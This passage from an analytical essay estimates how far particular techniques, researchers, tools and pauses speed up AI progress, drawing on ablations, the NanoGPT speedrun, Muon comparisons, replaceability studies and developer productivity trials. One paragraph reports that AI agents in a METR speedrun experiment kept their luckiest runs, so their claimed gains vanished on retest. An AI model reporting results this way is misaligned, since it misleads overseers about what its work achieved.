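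| Rescaling the signal before each block of the network instead of after it | 1.87 | 88 days |

The measured gain from even a single technique depends on the experiment. Earlier studies of rotary encoding found gains of 1.1x to 1.7x, which correspond to 13 to 74 days of progress.

The gains also don't multiply as neatly as the formula suggests. When Gundlach and colleagues reversed four improvements at once, they measured a combined gain of 1.33, or 40 days, whereas multiplying the individual gains gives 3.55, or 178 days. The size of the shortfall is uncertain, because comparing individual training runs, rather than curves fitted to many runs, gives a combined gain of 2.7, or 139 days. For the whole path from the older LSTM design to a modern Transformer, they measured a gain of 7.9, whereas multiplication gives 21.7.

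A likely reason is that engineers choose parts of a modern model to work well together. Removing one part also makes others less effective, so an ablation attributes some of their benefit to the removed part. If the inventors of all four improvements used ablations to estimate their own speed-ups, the total would be well above the actual combined speed-up.

### Gains that grow with scale

A compute-equivalent gain is a function f(C) of the compute C used by the old method. The new method needs C ÷ f(C) to match the old one's performance. For most of the components in the table, f seems to be nearly constant, but it rises with compute for the change from LSTMs to Transformers. The Transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows, with an exponent of 0.093 against 0.067 for the LSTM, so each tenfold increase in the LSTM's compute nearly doubles the gain.

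At 2017 levels of compute, the gain was about 77-fold, worth 20 months at today's pace. Extrapolating to 2023 levels gives a 352-fold gain for an early version of the Transformer, worth 27 months. A different method produced a smaller figure. MIT CSAIL's *From recurrent networks to GPT-4*, an account of the 2024 statistical study, equates the Transformer to almost two years of algorithmic progress. Algorithms account for 42 per cent of total progress, so that would bring AI forward by about ten months.

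Gundlach and colleagues trace 88 per cent of the progress they can account for, in log units, to the Transformer and a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. That share is less certain than it looks because it relies on the same long extrapolation. Changing the gap between the two exponents by a quarter moves the total gain since 2012 from 3,360 to between 485 and 35,860. But the same two changes accounted for most of the progress in every version they tried.

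Scale dependence makes it hard to estimate the effect of a new technique. The inventor can usually test it only on small models, and those tests could make a method that is very valuable at the frontier look mediocre, or one that is useless there look excellent.

### A competition with named contributors

Researchers can rarely tell who produced which part of AI progress. An exception is the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition to train a small language model as fast as possible. Entrants must reach a loss of 3.28 on a fixed collection of web text using eight Nvidia H100 chips. The target matches the loss of AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's reproduction of the smallest GPT-2 model. The competition's page, *modded-nanogpt*, lists the time, method and contributors for every record.

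METR (2026), a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, analysed the records up to March 2026. In 22 months, 36 contributors set 77 records and cut the training time from 45 minutes to 1.43 minutes. The average record was 4.6 per cent faster than the one before. If these gains carried over to frontier models, each record would bring AI forward by about six days, and all 77 would bring it forward by 16 months. Thirty-six average frontier researchers working for 22 months would bring AI forward by about two days, according to the share method.

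Most of the difference is due to ideas that already existed. METR classified the records with the help of an AI system and found that techniques imported from papers and software libraries had made training 6.7 times faster. Adapted techniques contributed a factor of 3.0, and ideas invented in the competition only 1.6. One record gained 30 per cent mainly by switching to a newly released library. Frontier companies could use that library without the competition, so the credit for any resulting speed-up to AI progress belongs to the people who wrote it.

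If only the invented ideas count, the 16 months shrink to 66 days. Even that estimate assumes the ideas work in models about a thousand times larger, and Keller Jordan, who founded the competition, has said some of them probably won't. Gundlach's *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* found similar total gains in models with 124 million and 1.5 billion parameters, which is somewhat more encouraging. But the gains were slightly larger in the small model, and some tricks, such as particular learning-rate adjustments, may work only at one size.

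The same analysis estimates that the efficiency of training GPT-2-sized models improved by about 1.6x a year from 2019 to 2026. Within the competition, times improved by more than 6x a year, but much of that gain came from adopting several years of already published research.

In a more typical contribution, three Yale students recently set a record by cutting the time by 0.6 seconds, to 81.2 seconds. They added an adjustable gate to part of the model, which let them shorten the training schedule. *modded nanoGPT WR* (djdumpling, 2026) describes dozens of failed experiments that came first. If the 0.7 per cent gain also worked at the frontier and every developer used it, it would advance progress there by about one day.

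Gains this small are hard to tell from luck, because training times vary from run to run. In July 2026, METR (2026) had AI agents try to improve on a record training time of 85.56 seconds, where one per cent is less than a second. Runs with two of the older models appeared to make progress, but their final programs were no faster than the starting point when METR retested them. The agents had tried many variations and kept the luckiest, a mistake people can also make when they try many variations and report the best one.

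### Muon, from a speedrun to large models

The competition's best-known invention is Muon, a new optimiser (the rule for adjusting a model's parameters after each batch of training text). AdamW, long the standard choice, sets a separate step size for each parameter, whereas Muon treats a whole matrix of parameters together. It averages the recent adjustments, then uses a short matrix calculation to make the update about equally strong in every direction, so that a few directions don't dominate. Jordan and several collaborators introduced Muon in 2024, and it set the third record.

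Muon then spread to much larger models. The team behind Kimi, a family of Chinese language models, changed the size of Muon's updates and added a feature of AdamW that keeps parameters from growing too large. According to *MuonAll* (2025), the team used this version to train Moonlight, a model with 16 billion parameters, on 5.7 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words). Kimi K2 later used another variant. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists GLM-4.5, GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4, also from Chinese companies, among the models trained with Muon.

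The Kimi team claimed that Muon needed only half as much compute as AdamW, which would make it worth 97 days. Other researchers have reported anything from the same saving to almost none. The most careful comparison, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (Wen, Hall and colleagues, 2025), tuned every optimiser separately and tested several model sizes and amounts of training text. The gain from Muon and similar optimisers fell from a factor of 1.4 in models with 0.1 billion parameters to 1.1 in models with 1.2 billion. At the larger size, Muon no longer improved scores on standard tests. Models trained with it averaged 67.0 per cent, against 67.2 for those trained with AdamW.

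*Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* (2025) found that Muon needed 10 to 15 per cent fewer tokens in models of up to 4 billion parameters. But *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reported that Muon needed about half the compute, and that its advantage grew slightly with model size.

*Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026), a follow-up to the careful comparison, again found a gain of about 1.1 for ordinary Muon at 1.2 billion parameters. A variant called MuonH kept a gain of 1.2 to 1.3, which increased with longer training.

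| Comparison with AdamW | Compute-equivalent gain | Gross speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Wen and colleagues, 0.1 billion parameters | 1.4 | 47 days |
| Wen and colleagues, 1.2 billion parameters | 1.1 | 13 days |
| *Practical Efficiency of Muon for Pretraining* | 1.11 to 1.18 | 15 to 23 days |
| *Muon: Training and Trade-offs* | 1.9 to 2.1 | 92 to 103 days |
| *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers II*, MuonH variant | 1.2 to 1.3 | 26 to 37 days |

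The 13 days are easier to believe than the 97, because Wen and colleagues show that a poorly tuned baseline can produce a large apparent gain. Many papers had compared new optimisers with AdamW using settings from the original GPT-3. In a model with 100 million parameters, choosing a better learning rate for AdamW made training up to twice as fast, so a new optimiser could appear to double efficiency without being any better than a well-tuned AdamW.

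Muon's advantage at the frontier is less clear. Wen and colleagues predicted from 16 training runs that Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters. In the follow-up, MuonH beat AdamW at 8 billion, though the researchers chose the settings for both runs by hand. Companies that spend heavily on each training run have also kept choosing Muon for much larger models. They would presumably have noticed if it were worse, but we can't tell from their choice how large the gain is.

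Most of these comparisons stop at the end of pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. Li, Gai and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap*, also fine-tuned the models, which means training them further for a particular use. With enough pretraining text, the models trained with AdamW did better after fine-tuning than those trained with Muon, and in larger models this happened at a lower ratio of text to parameters. A gain measured at the end of pretraining can therefore disappear in fine-tuning, before anyone uses the model.

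Muon's effect on timelines also depends on who adopts it. Suppose the leading company is six months ahead and keeps using AdamW while its nearest rival adopts a technique with a gain of 1.1. The rival closes the gap by 13 days, but the leader still reaches the milestone on the same date, so the speed-up is zero. The known users of Muon are mostly Chinese developers, and the leading American companies publish little about their training methods. If one of them reaches the milestone first without using Muon, the speed-up could be close to zero even if Muon works very well.

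Jordan and his collaborators also wouldn't deserve all the credit for the 13 days. Muon built on earlier optimisers that also worked on whole matrices, and the Kimi team changed it to work in large models. Other people might have found something similar a little later.

### What a one per cent gain costs

Measured gains can also be used to check the share method. If 5,000 researchers raise algorithmic efficiency by 1.10 log units a year, a one per cent gain takes 5,000 × 0.01 ÷ 1.10, or about 45 researcher-years. A team of five working for a year would therefore produce a gain of 0.11 per cent. That gain is worth 3.7 hours, the same as in the share method, because both calculations divide the field's progress equally among its members.

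The 45 researcher-years are an average. People added to the existing field would need more researcher-years for each gain, because they would duplicate some work and share the existing chips. If λ = 0.5 and labour's share of research effort is one third, an extra one per cent takes about 270 researcher-years.

A one per cent gain takes far less work in the NanoGPT speedrun than at the frontier. Based on interviews with two prolific contributors, METR estimated that it took about 16 hours, or $2,400 at $150 an hour. METR calls the estimate highly uncertain, but even if the true figure is ten times higher, at 160 hours, the frontier figure of 45 researcher-years (about 90,000 hours) is more than 500 times as large.

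Several things could explain the difference. A speedrun entrant can test an idea in less than two minutes, while a laboratory may need to spend millions of dollars to find out whether a change helps a frontier model. Entrants can also use published research without counting the hours that went into it, and their gains don't have to work at any other scale. The frontier figure, meanwhile, includes the time of researchers who weren't working on pretraining efficiency. The 16 hours are therefore a poor guide to how much research time it takes to speed up AI, but they show how easily somebody could overestimate the importance of a small experiment.

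The field's total gain also limits how many important papers there can be. A year's 1.10 log units are enough for 110 gains of one per cent, about 12 gains of 1.1-fold, or fewer than two doublings. If the field publishes 10,000 papers a year, at most about one in a hundred can add one per cent to what frontier developers already have, and fewer can if some add much more. Muon's 1.1-fold gain, if it held at the frontier, would equal the average output of 430 researcher-years.

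Wen and colleagues list ten recent optimisers with claimed speed-ups over AdamW of between 1.4 and 3 times. The largest gain in their own tests was 1.4 times. A developer generally picks one optimiser for a given part of a model, so the gains generally don't multiply. If they did, and all ten claims were true, they would bring AI forward by 2.7 years. A paper whose optimiser comes second may be correct and clever and still save no compute at the frontier, though it can help indirectly by giving someone else an idea or showing that an approach isn't worth trying.

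### Contributions that training compute doesn't capture

Some valuable work doesn't show up in measured efficiency. As developers connect more and faster chips, keeping them all busy gets harder. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* points out that if engineers solve this problem well enough to keep utilisation steady, an outsider sees growth in compute but no algorithmic progress. But if utilisation would otherwise have fallen from 40 to 36 per cent, their work is worth as much as a 1.11-fold efficiency gain, or 15 days of progress.

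Better training data saves compute, but the amount depends on the test. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* describes how Karpathy matched the largest GPT-2 model on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with less than a third as much training text. Part of the saving may have come from choosing text that resembled the test, and part from not training on the same text many times. The speedrun avoids this problem by keeping the data the same, so it can't measure improvements in data.

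Changes made after pretraining can produce larger gains than any in the table of ablations. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* cites an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to ten times more pretraining compute. By the formula, that is almost 11 months. The estimate leaves out the higher cost of running reasoning models, which is substantial.

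There may be no sensible experiment for measuring the gain from an evaluation or a user interface. A good test of coding ability can lower training costs only indirectly, by helping a laboratory choose the better of two methods, and the saving then counts as a gain from that method. Whoever wrote the test could ask the laboratory which method it would have chosen without it. If there is no answer, the only figure available is the share of the field's effort that went into the test.

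## Replaceability: what happens when a contributor is missing

A measured gain shows how much a technique saves, but not how long the field would have waited for it without its inventor. The replaceability discount corrects for this by crediting the inventor only for the delay before somebody else would have found the idea. When the contribution is work done in a job, the discount instead credits the person hired only for the difference in quality between them and the next candidate.

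### When someone else takes the job

Suppose the laboratory would otherwise have filled the team's five posts with people 90 per cent as productive. Then 90 per cent of the team's work would have happened anyway, and the earlier estimate of a 37-minute speed-up falls to just under four minutes. If the posts would have stayed empty for the first three months, nobody else would have done any of the team's work in that time, and the speed-up is about 12 minutes.

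Comparing a researcher only with the person they displace can understate their effect on the field, because the displaced person may take a job at another laboratory and displace somebody there. Suppose a researcher with a productivity of 1.3 displaces one with 1.2, who takes a job elsewhere from one with 1.1, who takes one from somebody with 1.0, who then leaves AI. Each of the three laboratories gains 0.1, so the field gains 0.3, the difference between the first person in the chain and the last. The discount for replaceability is 92 per cent if we count only the first laboratory's gain, but 77 per cent if we count the whole field's.

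The discount also depends on what limits hiring. If a company has a fixed number of posts, an extra applicant who is hired displaces someone else, but if it hires everyone who meets its standard, each good applicant adds to the staff and the discount is close to zero. Companies that double their staff in a year are probably in between, and an extra hire may partly replace one they would have made a few months later. An established employee who leaves is harder to replace than an applicant who never joined, because the replacement has to learn what the employee knew.

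### When someone else has the idea

Suppose a technique saves one per cent of training compute, for a gross speed-up of 1.4 days, and another group would have found it six months later. If the milestone is several years away, whoever reaches it will have the technique whether or not the original contributor found it, so the saving itself doesn't bring the date forward.

What remains is the extra research that laboratories do during those six months. Their chips go one per cent further, so they can run more experiments. If the elasticity of algorithmic progress to this saving is 0.5, algorithms improve 0.5 per cent faster for half a year. Algorithms supply 42 per cent of total progress, so

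net speed-up = 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 years × 0.42 = 0.00105 years, or about 9 hours

The gross figure is 34 hours, so the discount is 73 per cent. An elasticity of 0.5 is generous, because it treats the saving as a one per cent increase in every research input. The technique saves only on chips, which make up about two-thirds of research spending, so an elasticity of one third fits the earlier estimates better and gives a net figure of 6 hours. Erosion would reduce the gross and net figures by roughly the same proportion.

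The net speed-up grows with the other group's delay. At an elasticity of 0.5, it is 1.5 hours for a one-month delay and 18 hours for a one-year delay. The delay is uncertain. If there is a one in five chance that nobody else would have found the technique before the milestone, the expected speed-up rises by nearly 7 hours, because the direct gain is not lost in those cases.

The calculation leaves out what the other group does with the time it saves. On average, a one per cent gain takes the field about 45 researcher-years. If the other group would have spent that much effort on the technique but hears about it before starting, it can work on something else. With the group's usual share of chips, that work would bring AI forward by another 17 hours. If the group had nearly finished, or would have found the technique in an afternoon, it saves almost no effort.

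Ideas in fashionable areas are probably delayed least when a contributor is missing, since many people are looking for them. In the debate over whether safety researchers should publish, one advocate of caution argued that unusual research is less likely to shorten timelines but can shorten them a lot when it does. For example, a one per cent chance of doubling efficiency with a method nobody else would find is worth 23 hours, compared with 9 hours for a certain one per cent gain that a rival would have matched in six months.

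### Counting the same overlap twice

The estimate of 37 minutes for the team of five already includes a λ of 0.5, which halves it because researchers partly repeat each other's work. If a critic takes off another 80 per cent because other groups would have found most of the team's results, the estimate falls to 7 minutes, but this discounts the same overlap twice. If others would have found 80 per cent of the team's results, λ should be 0.2, and the estimate is 15 minutes with no further discount.

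The two corrections overlap completely only if repetition is the sole reason λ is below one. λ may also be below one because extra researchers have to wait for results they need, which is unrelated to rivals having the same idea. The discount for jobs is also separate, because it determines how much labour the team adds to the field, while λ determines how much that labour produces. Multiplying the two is therefore correct.

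An estimate that starts from effort should therefore use λ, erosion and a discount for jobs, but no further discount for rediscovery. An estimate that starts from a measured gain should use the rediscovery delay instead. In that case, λ matters only for the research that people do during the delay or with the time they save.

### The case against relying on replaceability

Replaceability can make almost any contribution look unimportant. In the dispute over RLHF, a critic argued that if other people would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work on it had made no difference to safety. Christiano replied that doing things sooner, and in a different way, matters a lot. He thought that work in most of science and engineering has its effect mainly in this way. He added that the critic's reasoning would also imply that scaling up language models had made no difference, because people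 would have done it for other purposes.

Replaceability should reduce the credit for a project's benefits and the blame for its harms by the same proportion. If a rival would have found a technique six months later, its inventor deserves credit for only six months of its safety benefits and blame for only six months of its effect on capabilities.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* (2023), by the AI safety company Conjecture, argues that safety researchers rely too much on replaceability. Conjecture points out that research is not an efficient market. Before ChatGPT, few people worked at the frontier and they faced little commercial pressure, so researchers could easily miss an idea that seemed obvious to one of their peers. Conjecture's example is chain-of-thought prompting, or asking a model to reason step by step. For a few years, few people knew about this outside a small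 circle around AI Dungeon, a text adventure game that runs on a language model. Laboratories began training models to use the method once it became widely known.

This is a good example because the idea was simple, valuable and easy to test, yet took years to spread. But it is only one case, and Conjecture chose it to make a point. Commercial pressure is also far greater now, so a similar trick would probably spread faster.

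Conjecture also argues that small gains compound. Its graph shows an exponential curve that, after a small early push, reaches a dangerous level of capability much sooner. In the comments on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, a critic objected that the supposedly small push moved the curve ahead by a third to a half of the time left before the dangerous level. The critic added that, on an exponential curve, the speed-up equals the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and compounding doesn't change it.

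A defender of the graph gave the example of a discovery that attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which grows by 20 per cent a year to more than $12 billion after ten years. But if total investment starts at $100 billion and grows at the same rate, the extra money puts investment 40 days ahead of schedule at the start, and it is still 40 days ahead ten years later.

This holds in any model where the pace of progress depends only on the level already reached, even if growth keeps accelerating. A one-off push moves the whole curve earlier by a fixed amount. The lead in time would grow only if progress slowed for some other reason, such as a shortage of chips.

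Conjecture makes a stronger argument when it warns that small accelerations would add up if every safety researcher relied on being replaceable. Suppose Alice would find a technique in January, Bob would find it in July, and nobody else would find it for another two years. If only Alice stops work, the technique arrives six months late, and if only Bob stops, it arrives on time. If both stop, it arrives two and a half years late, far more than the sum of their separate effects. So a discount that is right for one person is too large for a group making the same choice, at least when its members would have replaced each other. Safety researchers are a small part of the field, so most of their replacements would probably come from outside the group, but this is less certain in specialised areas.

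### When leading scientists die

Economists have studied replaceability using events that unexpectedly removed scientists. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) examines 452 eminent life scientists who died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research. It compares 3,076 narrow subfields where these scientists had worked with 31,142 similar subfields whose leading scientists were still alive. It defines the subfields with an algorithm that groups papers by topic, regardless of who wrote them or which papers they cite.

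After a scientist died, their former collaborators published 20.7 per cent fewer papers in the subfield, while non-collaborators published 8.6 per cent more. The overall total rose by about 5 per cent, though this estimate is imprecise. Non-collaborators took around five years to fully offset the collaborators' decline. The number of their papers that ranked among the most cited one per cent rose by 38 per cent.

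After a leading scientist died, most newcomers to the field came from other fields, and they entered mainly where the scientist had been especially prominent. These leading scientists had rarely controlled grants or journals, so Azoulay and colleagues think their presence alone had discouraged outsiders from competing with them.

The totals leave out the star's own papers, so they don't show that a star is fully replaceable. The newcomers made up for what the collaborators stopped producing, but we can't tell whether they also made up for what the star would have produced. They may also have published less in the fields they came from, in which case the subfield recovered at the expense of other research and science as a whole could still be behind.

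Scientists' output doesn't seem to recover after they lose a star collaborator. In *Superstar Extinction*, Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Wang (2010) examined 112 leading scientists who died suddenly and found that their collaborators' quality-adjusted output fell by 5 to 8 per cent and stayed lower. A replaceability discount based only on the next candidate's skills would leave out this kind of loss.

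These results transfer poorly to frontier AI. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields with a different structure, such as "big science", where expensive equipment concentrates research in a few large teams. An outsider may need only a grant and a small laboratory to enter a biology subfield, but can't take over an OpenAI researcher's project without OpenAI's chips and code. The replacement therefore has to come from inside the company or from one of its few rivals. The lasting loss to collaborators seems more likely to apply to AI, because AI researchers also depend on colleagues who know a system well.

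### Losing a whole country's research

The First World War removed a much larger contribution by cutting off scientists in the Allied countries from those in Germany and its allies, and an Allied boycott kept the two camps apart after the war. Iaria, Schwarz and Waldinger (2018), in *Frontier Knowledge and Scientific Production*, found that the share of citations going to recent research from the other camp fell by about 85 per cent. Citations to the other camp's pre-war research did not fall disproportionately, which suggests that scientists were unaware of the newer work rather than unwilling to cite it.

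Iaria and colleagues compared scientists who had relied on leading research from the other camp, such as American biochemists, with scientists who had relied on leading research from home, such as American biologists. After 1914, the biochemists' output fell by about 30 per cent relative to the biologists'. The loss was at least twice as large for scientists who had depended on the top one per cent of foreign research as for those who had depended on the top three or five per cent.

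If the missing research had been easy to replace at home, the biochemists would probably have kept up. This is evidence against very large discounts, especially for the best work. But German scientists had won more than 40 per cent of the pre-war Nobel Prizes in physics and chemistry, so their absence is weak evidence about the effect of losing five people. It is more like a leading AI company ceasing to publish, though researchers who move between companies take their knowledge with them, which was much harder across a wartime border.

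### Races for the same protein

Scientific races come closer to showing what would have happened without a particular contributor. *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science* (Hill and Stein, 2025) uses a public database of protein structures to find teams that independently solved the same structure. Researchers upload a structure around the time they submit their paper, and it stays confidential until the paper is published. If two teams upload the same structure before either upload becomes public, neither could have copied the other's from the database.

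In one such race, a team at the University of California, Irvine, released the structure of an enzyme complex on 19 June 2013. A team at Leiden University released nearly the same structure on 21 August. The Irvine team's net contribution was therefore to make this one result available 63 days sooner, however many years the work had taken.

Hill and Stein found 1,611 races like this among 67,297 projects, involving about 5 per cent of the projects. A scientist who had submitted a paper had a 3 per cent chance of losing a race before publication, but the structural biologists they surveyed guessed 27 per cent. AI researchers who feel sure someone else was about to publish their idea may be overestimating their rivals in the same way.

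The 5 per cent is a lower limit on replaceability, because it counts only rivals who had nearly finished. Other teams might have solved the same protein a year later, or started work on it if nobody had published. Hill and Stein also studied teams that were still working when they lost. These teams took 1.4 years longer to upload their results than teams that had already uploaded when they lost, and they often added new structures or more analysis of what the protein does. So some of the effort that would have gone into repeating the winner's result went into new work.

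Their best-known result, that losing a race reduces a paper's citations by 21 per cent, is less useful here because it measures credit rather than speed.

Rivals may be much more common for important discoveries. Hill and Stein's *Race to the Bottom* presents a model in which the projects with the most scientific potential attract the most competitors. If so, the discount should be highest for ideas that many people can see are valuable. Competition also seems to make scientists work faster. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*, scientists in the most competitive protein races uploaded their findings two months sooner than those working on lower-priority proteins. A team that loses a race may therefore still have sped up the result by making the winner hurry.

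Determining a protein's structure is an unusual research problem because it has one right answer. AI researchers can save one per cent of compute in many ways, so a rival can provide the same benefit with a different technique. This makes the benefit easier to replace than the technique. But if the two techniques work well together, the field would eventually have used both, so the rival's technique doesn't replace the benefit of the missing one.

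### How quickly others matched GPT-3

Early large language models provide some direct evidence from AI. In Rethink Priorities' *Understanding the diffusion of large language models*, Ben Cottier examined the spread of nine models similar to GPT-3. OpenAI published GPT-3 in May 2020, and DeepMind had a better model, Gopher, seven months later. The first successful, explicit replication of GPT-3 was Meta's OPT-175B, an equally good model completed after 23 months and released in May 2022.

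Seven months is the more relevant delay for frontier progress, because a company that can train its own model doesn't need a copy of someone else's. *Drivers of large language model diffusion*, from the same series, finds that before OPT-175B, groups mostly obtained models like GPT-3 through their own incremental research. We can't tell from the dates alone whether DeepMind would have built Gopher on the same schedule without seeing GPT-3. If it would have, OpenAI brought models of this quality forward by at most seven months. If GPT-3's success persuaded DeepMind to train Gopher or showed it how, the speed-up was longer.

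Cottier also thinks that delays in publishing GPT-3 and Gopher probably slowed the spread of similar models significantly. He expects his conclusions to change for future state-of-the-art models, so the seven months are better read as a historical estimate than a current one. Companies now reveal less about their methods, which makes copying slower. But more companies also have enough money and chips to make the same discovery independently.

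### The training pauses of 2026

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning aimed at deployment, and a hold on the company's largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports a pause of several weeks in its higher-risk training environments. In late September, OpenAI paused training of its latest models again, this time until it had more safeguards, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models* (2026).

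Published measures of frontier progress show no clear slowdown so far. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a capabilities index. The best score on it rose from 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 to 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, about 16 points a year, which is slightly faster than Epoch AI's estimated trend of 14. But OpenAI had presumably done most of the work on Astra before the pauses, so the effects of the pauses would appear mainly in later models.

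The index could not detect a two-week delay anyway. At 14 points a year, two weeks of progress is about half a point. Epoch AI has published scores of 142.3 and 142.7 for OpenAI's o1 in different editions of its tables, a difference almost as large. Record scores also tend to come months apart, on dates that depend on product launches and safety tests. METR's time horizons are no better for this purpose, because METR considers values above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the best models had reached that limit by May.

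Some research continues during a pause in training. Staff can analyse old results, write code and prepare the next run, and the company may be able to use the idle chips for other experiments. The company therefore recovers some of the lost progress soon after training resumes.

Rivals make the effect even harder to see. If the leading company is ten days ahead of its nearest rival and pauses for two weeks, the rival reaches the next milestone first, and the milestone arrives only ten days late. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 in the same week that OpenAI announced its September pause (Reuters, *Anthropic unveils Claude Opus 5.5*, 2026). But Anthropic had trained the model before it could react to the pause, so the release doesn't show that Anthropic replaced OpenAI's missing work.

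Azoulay and colleagues could compare thousands of subfields that had lost a leading scientist with thousands that had not. No such comparison is possible for OpenAI, because no otherwise identical company kept training through August. A six-month pause by every leading company would be easier to detect, because the index would end up about seven points below its trend. That pause would show how much those companies contribute together, but not how quickly the others would replace any one of them.

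## Tools that speed up other researchers, and feedback

Some projects affect AI progress mainly through other people. Somebody who builds a coding assistant, a search tool for papers or an aid for forecasting which experiments will work may do no AI research at all, yet help frontier researchers get more done. The hours spent building the tool are then a poor guide to its effect, and it is better to start from the people who use it:

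net speed-up in years = a × q × 0.07 × T

Here a is the share of frontier researchers who use the tool, q is the real gain in their output, and T is the number of years until a rival tool would have matched it. The 0.07 is the elasticity of overall progress to research labour. It is the product of labour's one-third share of research effort, a factor of 0.5 for duplication, and the 42 per cent of progress that comes from algorithms.

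| | Modest case | Generous case |
|---|---|---|
| Users among 5,000 frontier researchers | 100 (2%) | 1,000 (20%) |
| Gain in their output | 2% | 5% |
| Time until a rival tool matches it | 6 months | 1 year |
| Equivalent number of extra researchers | 2 | 50 |
| Speed-up before erosion | 7 minutes | 6.1 hours |

If the team of five spent its year building a tool, the tool would speed up AI progress by more than the 37 minutes from the team's own research only if it added more than five researcher-years to the field. Making 500 people one per cent more productive for a year would add exactly five. The modest tool adds one researcher-year and the generous tool adds 50.

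The gain, q, is the improvement over what users would otherwise have had. Frontier researchers already have coding agents, so a new agent counts only for its improvement over the old one. Even a 2 per cent gain is hard to reach. For example, a search tool that halves the time spent looking for papers frees 2 per cent of the week only for people who spent 4 per cent of it, or more than an hour and a half, on searching.

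T ends when a rival tool arrives, so the formula needs no further discount for replaceability. Ideally, the share of users should be weighted by research output. By one common estimate, the most prolific tenth of people in a field produce about half of its work, so a tool that only they used could cover about half of the field's research. A forecasting aid that spares people useless experiments also saves compute, which makes up two-thirds of research effort, so the multiplier for that saving is 0.14 instead of 0.07.

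### What controlled trials found

The gain in output is the hardest of these numbers to estimate. The most reliable evidence comes from trials that randomly assign access to AI. Cui, Demirer and colleagues (2025) combined three such trials, covering 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed large company. Developers who used an assistant that suggests code as they type completed 26 per cent more tasks. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be from 6 to 46 per cent. Less experienced developers gained more, so the average is a doubtful guide to how much frontier researchers would gain.

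METR's first trial, which used data from February to June 2025, found a slowdown instead. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed tasks from their own projects, and METR randomly chose the ones they could use AI for. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval of 2 to 39 per cent. The developers believed AI had saved them time, and on average overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points.

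A result like that makes the tool's estimated speedup negative. People who take 19 per cent longer on each task get 16 per cent less done in the same time. If a tool slowed 100 frontier researchers this much for six months, it would delay AI progress by about an hour, even if they liked using it.

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools, ten of the original developers and 47 new developers. This time, AI reduced the time per task by 18 per cent for the original developers and by 4 per cent for the new ones. The intervals run from a 38 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the original developers, and from a 15 per cent reduction to a 9 per cent increase for the new ones, so neither result rules out a small slowdown.

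METR considers this very weak evidence about how much the tools had improved, because the people and tasks that benefit most from AI tended to be missing from the trial. Between 30 and 50 per cent of the developers said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI, and one completed none of the tasks that had to be done without it. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI. Developers who ran several agents at once struggled to record how long a task took, since they did other work while they waited. METR thinks the true gain is probably larger than it measured.

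### Why people report larger gains

Surveys produce much higher figures. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers how much AI tools had raised the value of their work, and the median answers to three versions of the question ranged from 1.4x to 2x. When METR asked how much faster they worked with the tools, the median answer was 3x.

Several facts give reason to doubt these numbers. Only about 2 per cent of the people METR emailed took part. The median respondent recalled a gain of 1.3x for March 2025, a time when the developers in METR's first trial worked more slowly with AI than without it. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains, perhaps because they knew about that trial. Seven respondents gave at least two answers of 10x or more. METR could look at published work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the increase in value.

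Measured speedups also overstate a tool's value, because people do more of the tasks that the tool makes faster. Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours a week reading and thinking, which AI doesn't speed up, and 10 hours coding, which AI makes five times faster. The same work now takes 32 hours, a speedup of 1.25x. But the researcher soon starts spending half of a 40-hour week on coding. Without AI, the new week's work would take 20 + 100 = 120 hours, so the speedup looks like 3x. But the researcher would never have spent 100 hours on that code without AI, and some of it may add little value, such as a dashboard that is nice to have.

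Under some simplifying assumptions in METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* (2026), the gain in value is at least 1.25x, because the researcher could have kept to the old mix of tasks. It is at most 3x, because the new mix wasn't worth choosing before the tool sped up the work.

The highest well-known figure is the roughly 4x that Anthropic's staff reported for Claude Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a document on its abilities and risks. According to METR, the figure came from a Slack poll of 130 people. METR guesses that respondents to Anthropic's surveys think of how long their present tasks would take without AI, which corresponds to the 3x figure in the example. Cunningham and colleagues also think 4x is very likely too high.

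Others have tried to infer the gain from how much code people produce. Anthropic reported that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, argues that if each line is as good and as concise as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents have more than doubled researchers' output. He presents this as his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. Epoch AI used language models to estimate how long the work of engineers on Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, would have taken without AI. It treats the resulting gain as an upper limit, because without AI the engineers would have built less or built something different.

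### Why output shrinks at each stage

The largest study of whether more code means proportionally more output is evidence against that assumption. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. It matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. The table gives the combined effect of autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer and agents that work alone.

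| Stage | Output compared with no AI tools |
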